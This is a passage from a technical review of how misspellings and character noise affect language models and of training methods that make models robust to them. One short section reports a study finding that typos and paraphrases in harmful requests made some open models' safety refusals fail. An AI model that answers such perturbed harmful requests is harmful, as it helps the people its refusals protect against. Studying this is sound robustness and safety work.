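If exposure is the reason, errors that people really make should do less harm than random ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, with their keyboard-based typo generator, MulTypo. At a typo rate of 40%, the model scored 42.7 on school mathematics with MulTypo's errors, 36.2 with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and 26.0 with random typos. But on reading comprehension and translation, the Wikipedia misspellings did about as much harm as random typos, or more, although exposure should have made them the easiest. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the Wikipedia collection also includes some changes from one real word to another.

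Zhu and colleagues make a similar argument about tokens. In Llama-3.3-70B, scanning errors at a 20% rate split words into more pieces than letter swaps at a 10% rate, but they reduced accuracy less. The model solved 95% of arithmetic problems with clean text, 93% with scanning errors and 79% with swaps, though each score comes from only 100 questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce familiar pieces, but they didn't check how common those pieces are in training text. Wei Wang's team, which found scanning errors especially harmful, suspected that models rarely see such errors in training.

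Models trained on unusually clean text should also be more fragile. Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from text written by other models, which probably contains few typos. *LANTERN* (2026) found Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4 more vulnerable to noise than other models and attributes this to their synthetic training data. Labiosa and colleagues' results for Phi-3.5 support the same conclusion. But in Romanou and colleagues' tests on three sets of questions, the most harmful change to words lowered Phi-4-mini's score by 6.0 points, not much more than Gemma 3 4B's (5.5) or Llama-3.1-8B's (5.0).

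A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the natural misspellings left in and once with them removed. None of these studies does that, so exposure to misspellings remains a plausible but unproven explanation.

### Does size help?

Larger models usually lose a smaller share of their clean-text score when the text is corrupted, but there are many exceptions. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, larger models stayed more accurate than smaller ones with up to 16 misspelled tokens in a definition, though their accuracy still fell. Zhao and colleagues found that at a typo rate of 10%, Gemma 3 lost 9.9% of its score with 1 billion parameters, 5.7% with 4 billion and 3.7% with 12 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3 lost 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% as size increased, so its larger models had no clear advantage.

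Models of the same size can also differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose to typos. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy of 41 models on one test, but with typos it lost almost nine times as many points as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, which lost only 1.3. Unless that gap comes from the test's single random draw of errors, something about the newer model's training must matter more than its size.

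### Open models by task and language

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest test of open models, covering 18 models of 1 to 13 billion parameters across five tasks and 12 languages. They put typos into the questions but not into the instructions. The table gives Gemma 3 4B's scores in English, German, French and Hindi, where the test includes those languages.

| Task | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos | Score from guessing |
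|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 33 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 25 |
| Exam questions | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 25 |
| School mathematics | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | about 0 |
| Translation | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 | – |

The researchers conclude that reasoning tasks such as mathematics are the most vulnerable and that deciding whether one sentence follows from another is comparatively robust. Across the Qwen3 models, a 10% typo rate hardly changed scores on the sentence task, and a 70% rate lowered mathematics scores from about 40 to 27.

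But some of this apparent robustness comes from guessing. As typos rose from 10% to 70%, Gemma 3 4B lost more than half of its margin over guessing on the sentence task and two thirds on exam questions, but only 28% of its score in mathematics. MulTypo doesn't change numbers, which makes the mathematics test easier.

The effect of typos also varies by language. This table shows the share of the clean score lost with 10% typos, averaged over tasks. Negative numbers mean the score rose.

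| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues describe English as consistently the most robust language. This is true for Gemma and OLMo, but Qwen's performance dropped less in four other languages. Hindi and Bengali were generally less robust, perhaps because the models were trained on less text in those languages. The averages don't all cover the same tasks, so small differences mean little. Typos also hurt Gemma less when it translated from English than into English, probably because the typos are in the source text.

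*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* found nearly the opposite on the sentence task. Depending on the model, scores fell by 5.3 to 10.6 points in English but only 3.4 to 5.4 in Turkish. The researchers attribute this to the number and kind of words they misspelled in each language, which shows how much such rankings depend on the way a study adds noise.

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model on example requests and good answers so that it works as an assistant. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it raised scores on clean text but didn't reduce the drop caused by typos. Instruction-tuned Gemma models' mathematics scores fell from about 48 to 33 at a typo rate of 40%, and in many cases tuned models lost at least as many points as the untuned versions.

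The paper takes this as a sign that instruction tuning may make models more brittle. But a model with a higher clean score has more points to lose. If one model starts at 48 and another at 30, and both lose 30% of their score, the first loses about 14 points and the second loses 9. The results are good evidence that instruction tuning doesn't solve the problem, but weaker evidence that it makes models more brittle. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't make the models more robust either.

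### Text that people can hardly read

Models can sometimes understand text that is almost unreadable to people. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested models on school mathematics problems damaged in two ways. One method made four edits to each chosen word (a deletion, a replacement, a swap and an insertion). The other shuffled all the letters of each chosen word, turning "A robe takes 2 bolts" into "A bero tskea 2 tsolb". Neither method changed numbers or words of one or two letters. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

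| Model | Clean | Four edits, 30% of words | Four edits, all words | Shuffled, all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 62.0 | 5.5 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 | 17.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The four edits probably did more harm than shuffling because they remove some letters and add wrong ones, while shuffling keeps every letter. The problems have been public since 2021, so some models may also have recognised them from training. Zhuo and colleagues say that larger Qwen3 models are consistently more robust, but the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 235-billion one when they edited 30% of the words. This may be partly because the larger model uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token.

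Splitting words did little harm by itself. When correctly spelled problems were fed in one character at a time, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 91.4%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 93.6% to 88.3%. Most of the damage from heavy typos must therefore come from the wrong and missing letters.

The models usually wrote out a corrected version of the problem before solving it. An experiment with Qwen3-30B tested whether this helped. With 30% of words shuffled, the model solved 76.0% of problems when told to rewrite them first and 68.8% when told not to. With four edits in 30% of words, the difference was only about one percentage point.

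The model also wrote the corrections as whole words, not letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues infer that it recovers each word internally first and that rewriting mainly helps with the meaning of the whole problem. They attribute its tolerance of shuffling to how it encodes token positions, but didn't test that.

### Frontier models

Commercial models still lose accuracy to typos. Romanou and colleagues gave each word in six sets of multiple-choice questions a 50% chance of a typo, far more than in ordinary prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78.6% to 74.4%, keeping 95% of its original accuracy. GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting, fell from 74.0% to 64.7%, keeping 87%, about the same as the small Qwen3-4B (88%). GPT-5 also lost about 5 points on correctly spelled paraphrases of the questions, so its drop with typos may not be entirely due to spelling.

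Other tests show similar losses. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's score fell from 82.1% to 74.9% at a typo level of 5%, and to 68.8% when three quarters of the words contained typos. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* reports that errors within Korean characters lowered the scores of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B more than missing spaces did.

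The newest model in these studies is GPT-5.4, which Zhu and colleagues tested with errors in 10% of words. Without extended reasoning, its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 97% to 93% when they replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys, and to 82% when they swapped adjacent characters. Some swaps changed numbers, which no model can reliably undo. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer and may do better.

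Extended reasoning made GPT-5.4 more fragile, but it doesn't have this effect on every model. When 30% of words had four edits each, Qwen3-30B solved 48% of Zhuo and colleagues' problems without extended reasoning and 62% with it. In Romanou and colleagues' test of tens of thousands of questions, step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from noisy wording, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Given these results, the small GPT-5.4 test is weak evidence that reasoning generally makes models more sensitive to noise.

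### Typos and safety behaviour

Typos can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request. Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, altered harmful questions with ordinary typos and paraphrases and gave them to several open models trained to refuse such requests. The changes made some answers less safe and turned some unsafe answers into refusals. A safety test that uses only clean text could therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is with the messages people actually type.

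## Putting noise into the pretraining text

Developers can add misspellings to the training text instead of relying on those already in web pages. They must then decide what the model should predict where a word is misspelled. A masked-word model can train on the noisy text as it is, because few of its targets are misspelled and people rarely use such a model to write. A next-word model trained the same way learns to produce typos, so it needs different targets.

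### Masked words in noisy text

In *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages by Injecting Character-Level Noise*, Aepli and Sennrich (2021) wanted a German model to handle Swiss German, which spells many words differently. They continued pretraining a German BERT on standard German news in which 15% of the words had one random character deleted, replaced or inserted. For example, "This is a short example" might become "This ius a short example".

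Suppose the noisy text contains "The studebt handed in her essay". If training hides "essay", the model has to predict a correctly spelled word from a context with a typo, which is a useful skill. If training hides "eb", one of the three tokens in "studebt", the target is a fragment of the typo and teaches the model little. When only 15% of the words contain errors, most targets come from correctly spelled words and are therefore useful.

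*CharBERT* (2020) avoids faulty targets by dropping, adding or swapping letters inside words and training the model to predict the original word, so the target for "studebt" is "student". This is much closer to spelling correction than ordinary masked-word prediction is. Because a typo can change the number of tokens in a word, the model predicts the word from a separate list of whole words. Ordinary masking continues alongside this task, on tokens without typos.

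In Aepli and Sennrich's experiment, adding noise during continued pretraining had little effect. They fine-tuned the models to label each word's part of speech in clean standard German, then tested them on Swiss German. Accuracy was 52.1% after continued pretraining on clean German, 53.9% after noisy German and 72.1% after real Swiss German. Random typos could supply only part of what the real text did, since Swiss German also differs from standard German in word order and grammar. Adding noise during fine-tuning helped far more than adding it during continued pretraining.

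### Why next-word models need other targets

When a next-word model trains on noisy text, every token is a target as well as an input. If "The student" is corrupted to "The studebt", training raises the probability of "stud" after "The", then of "eb", then of "t". The model learns to predict these typos about as often as they occur, as it does with natural misspellings, so they appear in the text it writes.

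One remedy is to leave misspelled words out of the loss. A misspelling such as "studebt" stays in the model's input, but only correct words such as "handed" count toward the loss. *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts* (Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa, 2025) combines this with distribution matching against the original model.

### Matching the original model's predictions

The method starts by choosing a corruption rate for each document, here the probability that any given word gets an error. A program draws two random numbers, *u*₁ and *u*₂, between 0 and 1 and sets the rate *s* to

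*s* = 0 if *u*₁ ≤ 0.5, and *s* = *u*₂ otherwise.

Half of the documents stay clean, and the rest range from almost clean to almost entirely misspelled. On average, a quarter of all words get an error. For each error, the program inserts, deletes or replaces a letter, or swaps two letters. The swapped letters don't have to be adjacent, so "recorded" can become "cerorded", which is harsher than a typical typing slip.

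The program then tokenizes the clean and noisy versions separately. Typos change the number of tokens, so the program also records which position in the clean version corresponds to each correctly spelled token in the noisy one. Two copies of the model read the two versions. Training updates only one copy and leaves the original fixed.

| Next token in the noisy text | What the learning model has read | What the original model has read | Counts in the loss? |
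|---|---|---|---|
| stud, eb, t | The (and any earlier pieces of the typo) | – | no |
| handed | The studebt | The student | yes |
| in | The studebt handed | The student handed | yes |
| her | The studebt handed in | The student handed in | yes |

The loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σⱼ Σᵥ *P*₀(*v* | *c*ⱼ) log *P*(*v* | *c̃*ⱼ),

where *P*₀ gives the original model's probabilities and *P* the learning model's. The first sum runs over the *N* tokens that belong to correctly spelled words, and the second over every token *v* in the vocabulary. *c*ⱼ is the clean text before token *j*, and *c̃*ⱼ is the same stretch with its typos.

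The target is the original model's full set of probabilities for the next word, not just the word that came next. Suppose the original model gives "handed" 60% and "read" 40% after "The student", while the learning model gives them 30% and 70% after "The studebt". The loss at that position is −(0.6 log 0.3 + 0.4 log 0.7) = 0.87. The lowest possible loss is 0.67, which the learning model would reach if it also gave 60% and 40%. The difference of about 0.19 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

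The clean half of the data protects what the model already knows. On a clean document, both copies read the same text and start out identical, so the loss starts at its minimum and any later drift between them raises it.

Kojima and colleagues trained only the small matrices they added to the model's layers, a technique called LoRA. Switching these matrices off restores the original model, so one set of weights can serve as both copies. They trained for 1,000 steps on about 64 million tokens of web text, which is tiny by pretraining standards.

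### Results by model and kind of noise

Kojima and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, giving each four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of film reviews that each model correctly classified as positive or negative, before and after the noisy training. About half of the words in the noisy reviews had errors.

| Model | Clean | The four trained kinds of error | Unseen kinds of error | Real misspellings |
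|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 62.4 → 64.5 | 50.7 → 55.1 | 51.5 → 53.1 | 53.2 → 56.8 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 93.0 → 93.0 | 88.9 → 90.8 | 90.5 → 90.5 | 83.4 → 84.4 |
| Pythia (2.8 billion) | 88.1 → 90.0 | 77.1 → 81.7 | 79.6 → 81.5 | 69.8 → 71.7 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 95.2 → 94.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 92.3 → 93.7 | 84.3 → 87.6 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 94.6 → 94.6 | 90.9 → 93.0 | 92.0 → 92.7 | 85.1 → 88.3 |

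The unseen errors were a hyphen inside a word, a capital letter in the wrong place and a masked character. Across this task and a second one, sorting news stories into four topics, the training improved all 50 scores on the error types it had used. On unseen types, it improved 35 of the 40 scores, left three unchanged and lowered two. Each score comes from about 900 or 1,000 texts, so a one-point gain could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

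Kojima and colleagues note that the improvement tends to shrink as models grow, and suggest that larger models have already learned many misspellings from the web. The shrinkage roughly holds for artificial errors when the improvement is measured in percentage points, but larger models had also lost less accuracy to begin with. On the film reviews, GPT-2 XL regained 38% of the accuracy it had lost to the kinds of error used in training, compared with 64% for Mistral and 57% for Llama 3. The method therefore seems at least as effective in the larger models tested, although it makes less practical difference to them.

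The real misspellings came from a list of errors that people had made, and the researchers inserted them into texts far more often than people make them. On four classification tasks, 17 of the 20 scores rose. Llama 3 gained 2.7 points on average, more than Gemma 2 (0.8) or GPT-2 XL (1.6), so there is no sign here that the benefit disappears in larger models. The real misspellings lowered Llama 3's film-review score more than the artificial errors did, perhaps because one real misspelling can change several letters.

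Results on writing tasks were more mixed. On noisy articles, Mistral's ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, rose from 30.8 to 35.1, close to its 35.8 on clean articles. GPT-2 XL's score fell from 17.6 to 15.9. When the models corrected real typos from GitHub, Pythia's share of perfect corrections rose from 41.7% to 60.5%, but Llama 3's rose only from 82.9% to 84.0%.

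Performance on clean text stayed nearly the same. Perplexity on two collections of web text rose by at most about 3%, and scores on six standard English tests changed by about a point or less.

### What plain next-word training did to the same models

To find out which parts of the method matter, Kojima and colleagues trained the models with several alternatives to it, using the same settings. These are Llama 3's scores on the news task, where guessing among the four topics would give 25%.

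| Continued pretraining | Clean | Artificial errors | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 78.5 | 77.6 |
| Next-word prediction, clean text | 68.9 | 73.9 | 71.8 |
| Next-word prediction, clean text with BPE-dropout | 1.1 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Next-word prediction, noisy text | 4.3 | 0.8 | 8.6 |
| The same, without misspelled words as targets | 63.3 | 41.1 | 48.5 |
| Distribution matching | 83.8 | 82.1 | 80.7 |

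After plain next-word training on noisy text, the model scored only 8.6% on real misspellings. It scored even lower on clean text, so the result doesn't show that it had become especially sensitive to typos. Both scores are far below guessing, probably because the model had stopped answering with one of the four topics at all. Leaving out the misspelled targets raised the score on real misspellings to 48.5%, still far below the untrained model's 77.6%. This improvement fits the idea that learning to write typos causes much of the harm.

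Training on clean text also lowered the model's clean score by 14 points, so the training settings were harmful. Kojima and colleagues attribute this to the small batches (only eight sequences for Llama 3), which can make training unstable. GPT-2 XL's score on real misspellings fell from 48.3% to 36.7% after training on noisy text, but it also fell to 38.3% after training on clean text, so most of the loss occurred without the added noise.

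This weakens the comparison's support for distribution matching. The method clearly works better in these settings, but part of its advantage may come from its loss, which keeps the model close to the original. A fairer test would compare it with next-word training that uses batches large enough to preserve performance on clean text.

### Similar outputs and similar hidden states

The distribution-matching loss compares only the probabilities that the two copies produce at correctly spelled words, not their hidden states. At any layer, the states for "stud", "eb" and "t" can therefore differ greatly from the state for "student", as long as the model can still use them to predict what follows. Training of this kind may well make the states more similar, but Kojima and colleagues measured only the outputs, so their accuracy gains are not evidence that it does.

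Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, tested the hidden states more directly. They continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on German, Italian and Arabic, using either clean text or text with one of several kinds of noise. The noisy versions used Kojima and colleagues' half-clean mixture. They then froze the model, trained simple probes on its last-layer states for standard-language text, and tested the probes on dialect text.

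Training with character noise gave the best dialect scores in six of nine combinations of language and task. In German, for example, the probe identified the purpose of a dialect request 61.1% of the time with the original model, 65.4% after training on clean text and 71.2% after training with character noise. The scores after training are averages over three runs.

Clean training also raised dialect scores, unlike in Kojima and colleagues' test. Averaged over the nine combinations, it added 2.8 points, while training with character noise added 4.3. About two thirds of the benefit came from more training in the language, and the noise contributed around 1.5 points. In a study that compared noisy training only with an untrained model, the whole gain would appear to come from the noise.

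The noise added 3.8 points over clean training in German, 0.7 in Italian and nothing in Arabic. Srivastava and Chiang say the German dialects differ from the standard mainly in spelling, while the Arabic dialects also differ widely in vocabulary and word forms, which random typos can't imitate. Llama 2's tokenizer may also matter. It already splits Arabic into pieces of about one character, so errors in a quarter of the words raised the tokens per word only from 5.43 to 5.48.

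They also found that training with character noise was associated with more similar representations of standard and dialect text, while clean training and random token replacement were associated more with better prediction of the text. This is some evidence that character noise aligns hidden states, but it is correlational and comes from dialects rather than typos.

### Lower divergence without better answers

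Tao and colleagues continued training several language models on noisy text, changing only the upper layers. They report that this made the models' next-word probabilities after clean and noisy prompts much more similar. This table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, where lower means more similar.

| Continued training | 10% of characters replaced | 10% of words deleted |
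|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Text with character noise | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Text with word noise | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The divergence for character noise fell by more than 40%, while the divergence for word noise was already low and barely changed. The spread between models for character noise rose from 4.9% to about 12%, so the training helped some much more than others. Tao and colleagues suggest that each model improves from its own starting point because the training doesn't push them all towards a common representation.

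Surprisingly, training with word noise helped against typos as much as training with typos did. This may be partly because the two averages cover different numbers of models, nine for character noise and six for word noise. Both kinds of training may also have made the predictions depend less on the exact prompt, which would lower the divergence even if the models understood misspelled words no better.

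This danger showed up in the same paper when Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of finished models on pairs of clean and corrupted text. The noise measure improved, but task accuracy fell to almost zero. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the models kept their accuracy on clean text but gained only 5 to 8 points on noisy film reviews. Models that were already fairly robust did not improve.

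Tao and colleagues conclude that developers have to build in robustness during training, because adding it afterwards fails. Kojima and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion is too general, since they improved finished models with little harm to performance on clean text. The choice of loss and how much the weights change probably matter more than whether the model is already finished.

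### A switch between correct and faulty writing

Noise in pretraining is harder to study because it requires training a model from scratch. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made this practical by using an artificial language with only three symbols. A grammar builds each string in several stages, replacing one symbol with two or three others according to fixed rules. The strings are hundreds of symbols long, and a program can check whether a string is valid. The models were about the size of the smallest GPT-2.

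To test robustness, the researchers took the first 50 symbols of a valid string and gave each a 15% chance of being replaced by a random symbol. The model then completed the damaged beginning. A completion counted as correct only if it formed a valid string with the original beginning, so the model had to continue as if the errors weren't there.

Models trained only on valid strings succeeded about 30% of the time. Adding errors to the training data raised accuracy to 79% when the errors were random symbols and 82% when they were random changes one stage earlier in the grammar, which alter two or three neighbouring symbols at once. Accuracy rose to 60% when the errors followed a fixed pattern of substitutions. Damaging a tenth of the training strings was enough for these gains, and damaging all of them made little further difference.

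These high scores required sampling at temperatures below 1, which favour the most probable next symbols. At temperature 1, a model picks each symbol with the probability it has learned. At this setting, the same models usually completed a correct beginning correctly, but they followed a damaged one with more mistakes. Given no beginning, they produced faulty strings about as often as such strings occurred in training.

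Allen-Zhu and Li use the term "mode switch" for a model's change between correct and faulty writing. Models learn to do this because expecting more mistakes after early ones lowers their next-word loss. Sampling at a low temperature suppresses the faulty mode because the correct symbol is usually still the most probable one at each position.

Kojima and colleagues' loss should avoid the switch, since the targets after a misspelled word come from a model that has read the clean text. Neither study tests this. The artificial language also has one token per symbol, so an error never splits anything into new tokens, which makes it closer to replacing a word than to misspelling one.

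Real models show something similar when their input looks unusual. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave models correctly spelled requests split into single characters. Pretrained versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 answered with strange spellings such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Versions trained to work as assistants wrote much better, mostly because of the first stage of that training, in which models learn from example answers. Allen-Zhu and Li had suggested that such training might be needed to keep a model in its correct mode. In both cases the form of the input carried over into the output, though the parallel is loose because the requests in *Broken Tokens?* contained no errors.

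### Noise in training for other purposes

Some researchers add noise to pretraining text to get more out of a limited amount of it, rather than to help models handle noisy prompts. For example, in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the usual amount for that size. Without noise, the model's loss on new text was lowest, at 4.015, after 16 passes, then rose as the model began to memorize the training text.

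Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones delayed the minimum loss to the 28th pass and lowered it to 3.841, which corresponds to a 16% lower perplexity. Replacing the same share with a mask symbol lowered it only to 3.910. Chen and colleagues suggest that random tokens work better because, unlike masks, they leave the model to judge from context which tokens are wrong.

This method always uses the original tokens as targets, so the model reads errors but doesn't learn to write them. This is simple to do because replacing one token with another leaves all positions unchanged. Typos change the number of tokens, so Kojima and colleagues had to match up positions in two versions of the text. The random-token method might also make models more robust to wrong words, but Chen and colleagues evaluated their models only on clean text.

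In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) wanted models to learn well from a corpus that contains useless material. Before ordinary pretraining, they briefly trained models on sequences generated by 1,000 small neural networks with random weights. These sequences look like noise but have patterns that a model can learn. The researchers then pretrained the models on web text in which they had replaced some sequences with random tokens.

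With 15% of the sequences replaced, a 1-billion-parameter model given the extra stage of only 65 million tokens needed 49% fewer tokens of web text to match the final loss of a model without it. Part of the benefit does not depend on noise. In runs with a smaller model, the extra stage lowered the loss by 0.026 when the web text was clean and by 0.052 when half of the sequences were random.

Guo and colleagues also measured how much attention corrupted tokens paid to other corrupted tokens. In models without the extra stage, this share grew during noisy pretraining, as if they were predicting noise from noise. In models with the extra stage, it started higher but soon fell below the other models' level. The researchers conclude that the extra stage changes how a model learns from the noisy text that follows, rather than directly teaching it to ignore noise. They mainly measured loss on clean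 text, so a model that learns well from noisy text by this measure may still be no better at reading a misspelled prompt.

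## Training objectives that pull clean and corrupted versions together

Distribution matching compares a model's predictions after clean and noisy text, but the hidden states can still differ. Contrastive training compares the representations directly. Developers can use it during pretraining, as in Robust Contrastive Pretraining, or to prepare a search engine for misspelled queries. Most of the detailed evidence comes from sentence-embedding models.

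### The contrastive loss for three sentences

A model trained only to minimize the squared distance between the clean and corrupted texts' vectors, ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x̃*)‖², can reach a loss of zero by giving every text the same vector, which makes the vectors useless. Contrastive training avoids this by training the model to identify which of several corrupted sentences came from a given clean one.

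Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between clean sentence *i* and corrupted sentence *j*. Dividing by a constant *τ*, taking exponentials and dividing by their sum turns the similarities into probabilities:

*p*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ/*τ*).

A clean sentence and its own corrupted version form a positive pair, and the other corrupted sentences in the batch are the negatives. The InfoNCE loss for sentence *i* is −log *p*ᵢᵢ, where *p*ᵢᵢ is the probability the model gives the right match, computed with temperature *τ*. The loss is small when this probability is high.

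This table works through a batch of three with invented similarities and a temperature of 0.1.

| Clean sentence | "The studebt handed in her essay" | "The teacher handed back her esasy" | "Stir the sopu for ten minutes" | Probability of the right match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student handed in her essay | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 26% | 1.35 |
| The teacher handed back her essay | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 94% | 0.07 |
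| Stir the soup for ten minutes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 99% | 0.01 |

In the top row, the exponentials of 5, 6 and 3 are about 148, 403 and 20, so the right match gets a probability of 148/572, or 26%. The average loss for the batch is 0.47. If a model gave every text the same vector, all the similarities would be 1. Each match would then get a probability of one third, and the loss would be log 3, or 1.10.

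The slope of the loss with respect to each similarity is (*p*ᵢᵢ − 1)/*τ* for the positive pair and *p*ᵢⱼ/*τ* for a negative. For the student sentence, the slope is −7.4 for its misspelled version, 7.1 for the teacher sentence and 0.4 for the soup sentence. Training therefore pulls the misspelled version closer, pushes the teacher sentence away and hardly moves the soup sentence.

Lowering the temperature concentrates training more strongly on the most confusing negatives. At a temperature of 0.1, training pushes the teacher sentence away 20 times as hard as the soup sentence. The ratio is 403 at a temperature of 0.05 and only 1.35 at 1.

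### Alignment, uniformity and collapse

Writing out the logarithm splits the loss into two parts:

−log *p*ᵢᵢ = −*s*ᵢᵢ/*τ* + log Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ/*τ*).

The first part rewards similarity within the positive pair, and the second penalizes similarity to everything in the batch. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave each part a measure of its own. For vectors *f*(*x*) of length 1, these are

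alignment = E‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁺)‖²,

uniformity = log E exp(−2‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖²),

where *x* and *x*⁺ are a positive pair, *x* and *y* are random texts, and lower is better for both. A model with one vector for everything scores a perfect 0 on alignment but also 0 on uniformity, which is the worst possible value. If random texts had vectors at right angles to each other, uniformity would be −4.

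Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives grows, the contrastive loss (minus a constant) approaches the sum of two terms. Perfect alignment minimizes the first, and spreading the vectors evenly over the sphere minimizes the second, if a perfectly even spread is possible. No model can achieve both perfectly on a finite set of texts and their corrupted versions, because perfect alignment maps all versions of a text to one point, so the set occupies only finitely many points and leaves the rest of the sphere empty.

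Many language models place their vectors in a narrow cone, which inflates cosine similarity. Contrastive training spreads the vectors more uniformly, so it can lower the raw similarity between clean and corrupted text while making the corrupted version easier to match to its original.

Like negatives, a reconstruction term protects against collapse. It trains a second network, the decoder, to recover the original from the vector. If every text had the same vector, the decoder could do no better than output the average of all the originals.

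Training can also pull corrupted text toward a fixed target. In *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024) used an existing embedding model, LASER, as a frozen teacher to encode standard English sentences. A student model encoded versions with typos, slang and abbreviations, and was trained to minimize the squared distance between its vectors and the teacher's. Because the teacher's vectors are fixed and differ between sentences, a student that gave every sentence the same vector would match them poorly. The student scored up to twice as well as LASER on real social-media text and up to 11 times as well on artificial noise. On standard text, it did about as well as LASER or better.

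### Dropout as a substitute for noisy text

The two versions of a text can have identical words. During training, *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) passed each sentence through BERT twice with dropout, which randomly set 10% of the network's internal values to zero. The same sentence therefore got two slightly different vectors, which formed the positive pair. The other sentences in the batch were the negatives.

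Gao and colleagues compared this with pairs in which one version also had altered words. The score is the rank correlation (times 100) between the model's and humans' similarity ratings of clean sentence pairs.

| Difference between the two versions | Score |
|---|---|
| Dropout only | 82.5 |
| Synonym for one word | 77.4 |
| One word deleted | 75.9 |
| 30% of words deleted | 68.2 |
| 15% of words replaced with BERT's guesses | 62.2 |
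| No difference (dropout off) | 71.1 |

With dropout off, the two vectors are identical, so their similarity is always 1 and training only pushes different sentences apart, including those that mean nearly the same.

Word edits probably hurt performance because they often change a sentence's meaning. If training treats "The dog did not bite" and "The dog did bite" as a positive pair, the model learns to ignore "not". The test used only clean sentences, so it measures how much corrupted pairs hurt performance on clean text but not how much they help on noisy text.

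Gao and colleagues got better results from entailment pairs that people had written, in which the second sentence must be true if the first is. Training on these pairs gave a score of 84.9, and adding contradictions of the first sentence as extra negatives raised it to 86.2. Contradictions often share many words with the original, so the model learns from them which small differences matter.

### One recipe for eight encoders

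When Tao and colleagues deleted words from text, nine finished embedding models lost accuracy at almost the same rate. To find out why, they took eight encoders with no sentence-level training, which by their count represent six approaches to pretraining: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ALBERT, ELECTRA, DeBERTa, XLNet and the encoder half of T5. They trained each with InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.05 for 5,000 steps on 50,000 entailment pairs, and measured the decay rate *k* before and after.

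| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate *k*, deleted words | 2.1–9.7 | 1.41–1.57 |
| Spread between models, deleted words | 14.3% | 2.8% |
| Spread between models, replaced characters | 29.7% | 13.0% |

After training, the eight models kept 72% to 77% of their clean score when a fifth of the words were deleted. Their decay rates covered the same range as those of the nine finished models. In a separate run with BERT, the change took about 200 steps.

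None of the training pairs contained artificial noise. The models may have become robust to missing words because entailment pairs differ widely in wording. "A boy in a red coat kicks a ball" entails "A boy is playing", and a model that gives these sentences similar vectors has learned to represent the meaning without several of the words. Gao and colleagues measured a word overlap of 39% in entailment pairs from two collections, one of which Tao and colleagues used.

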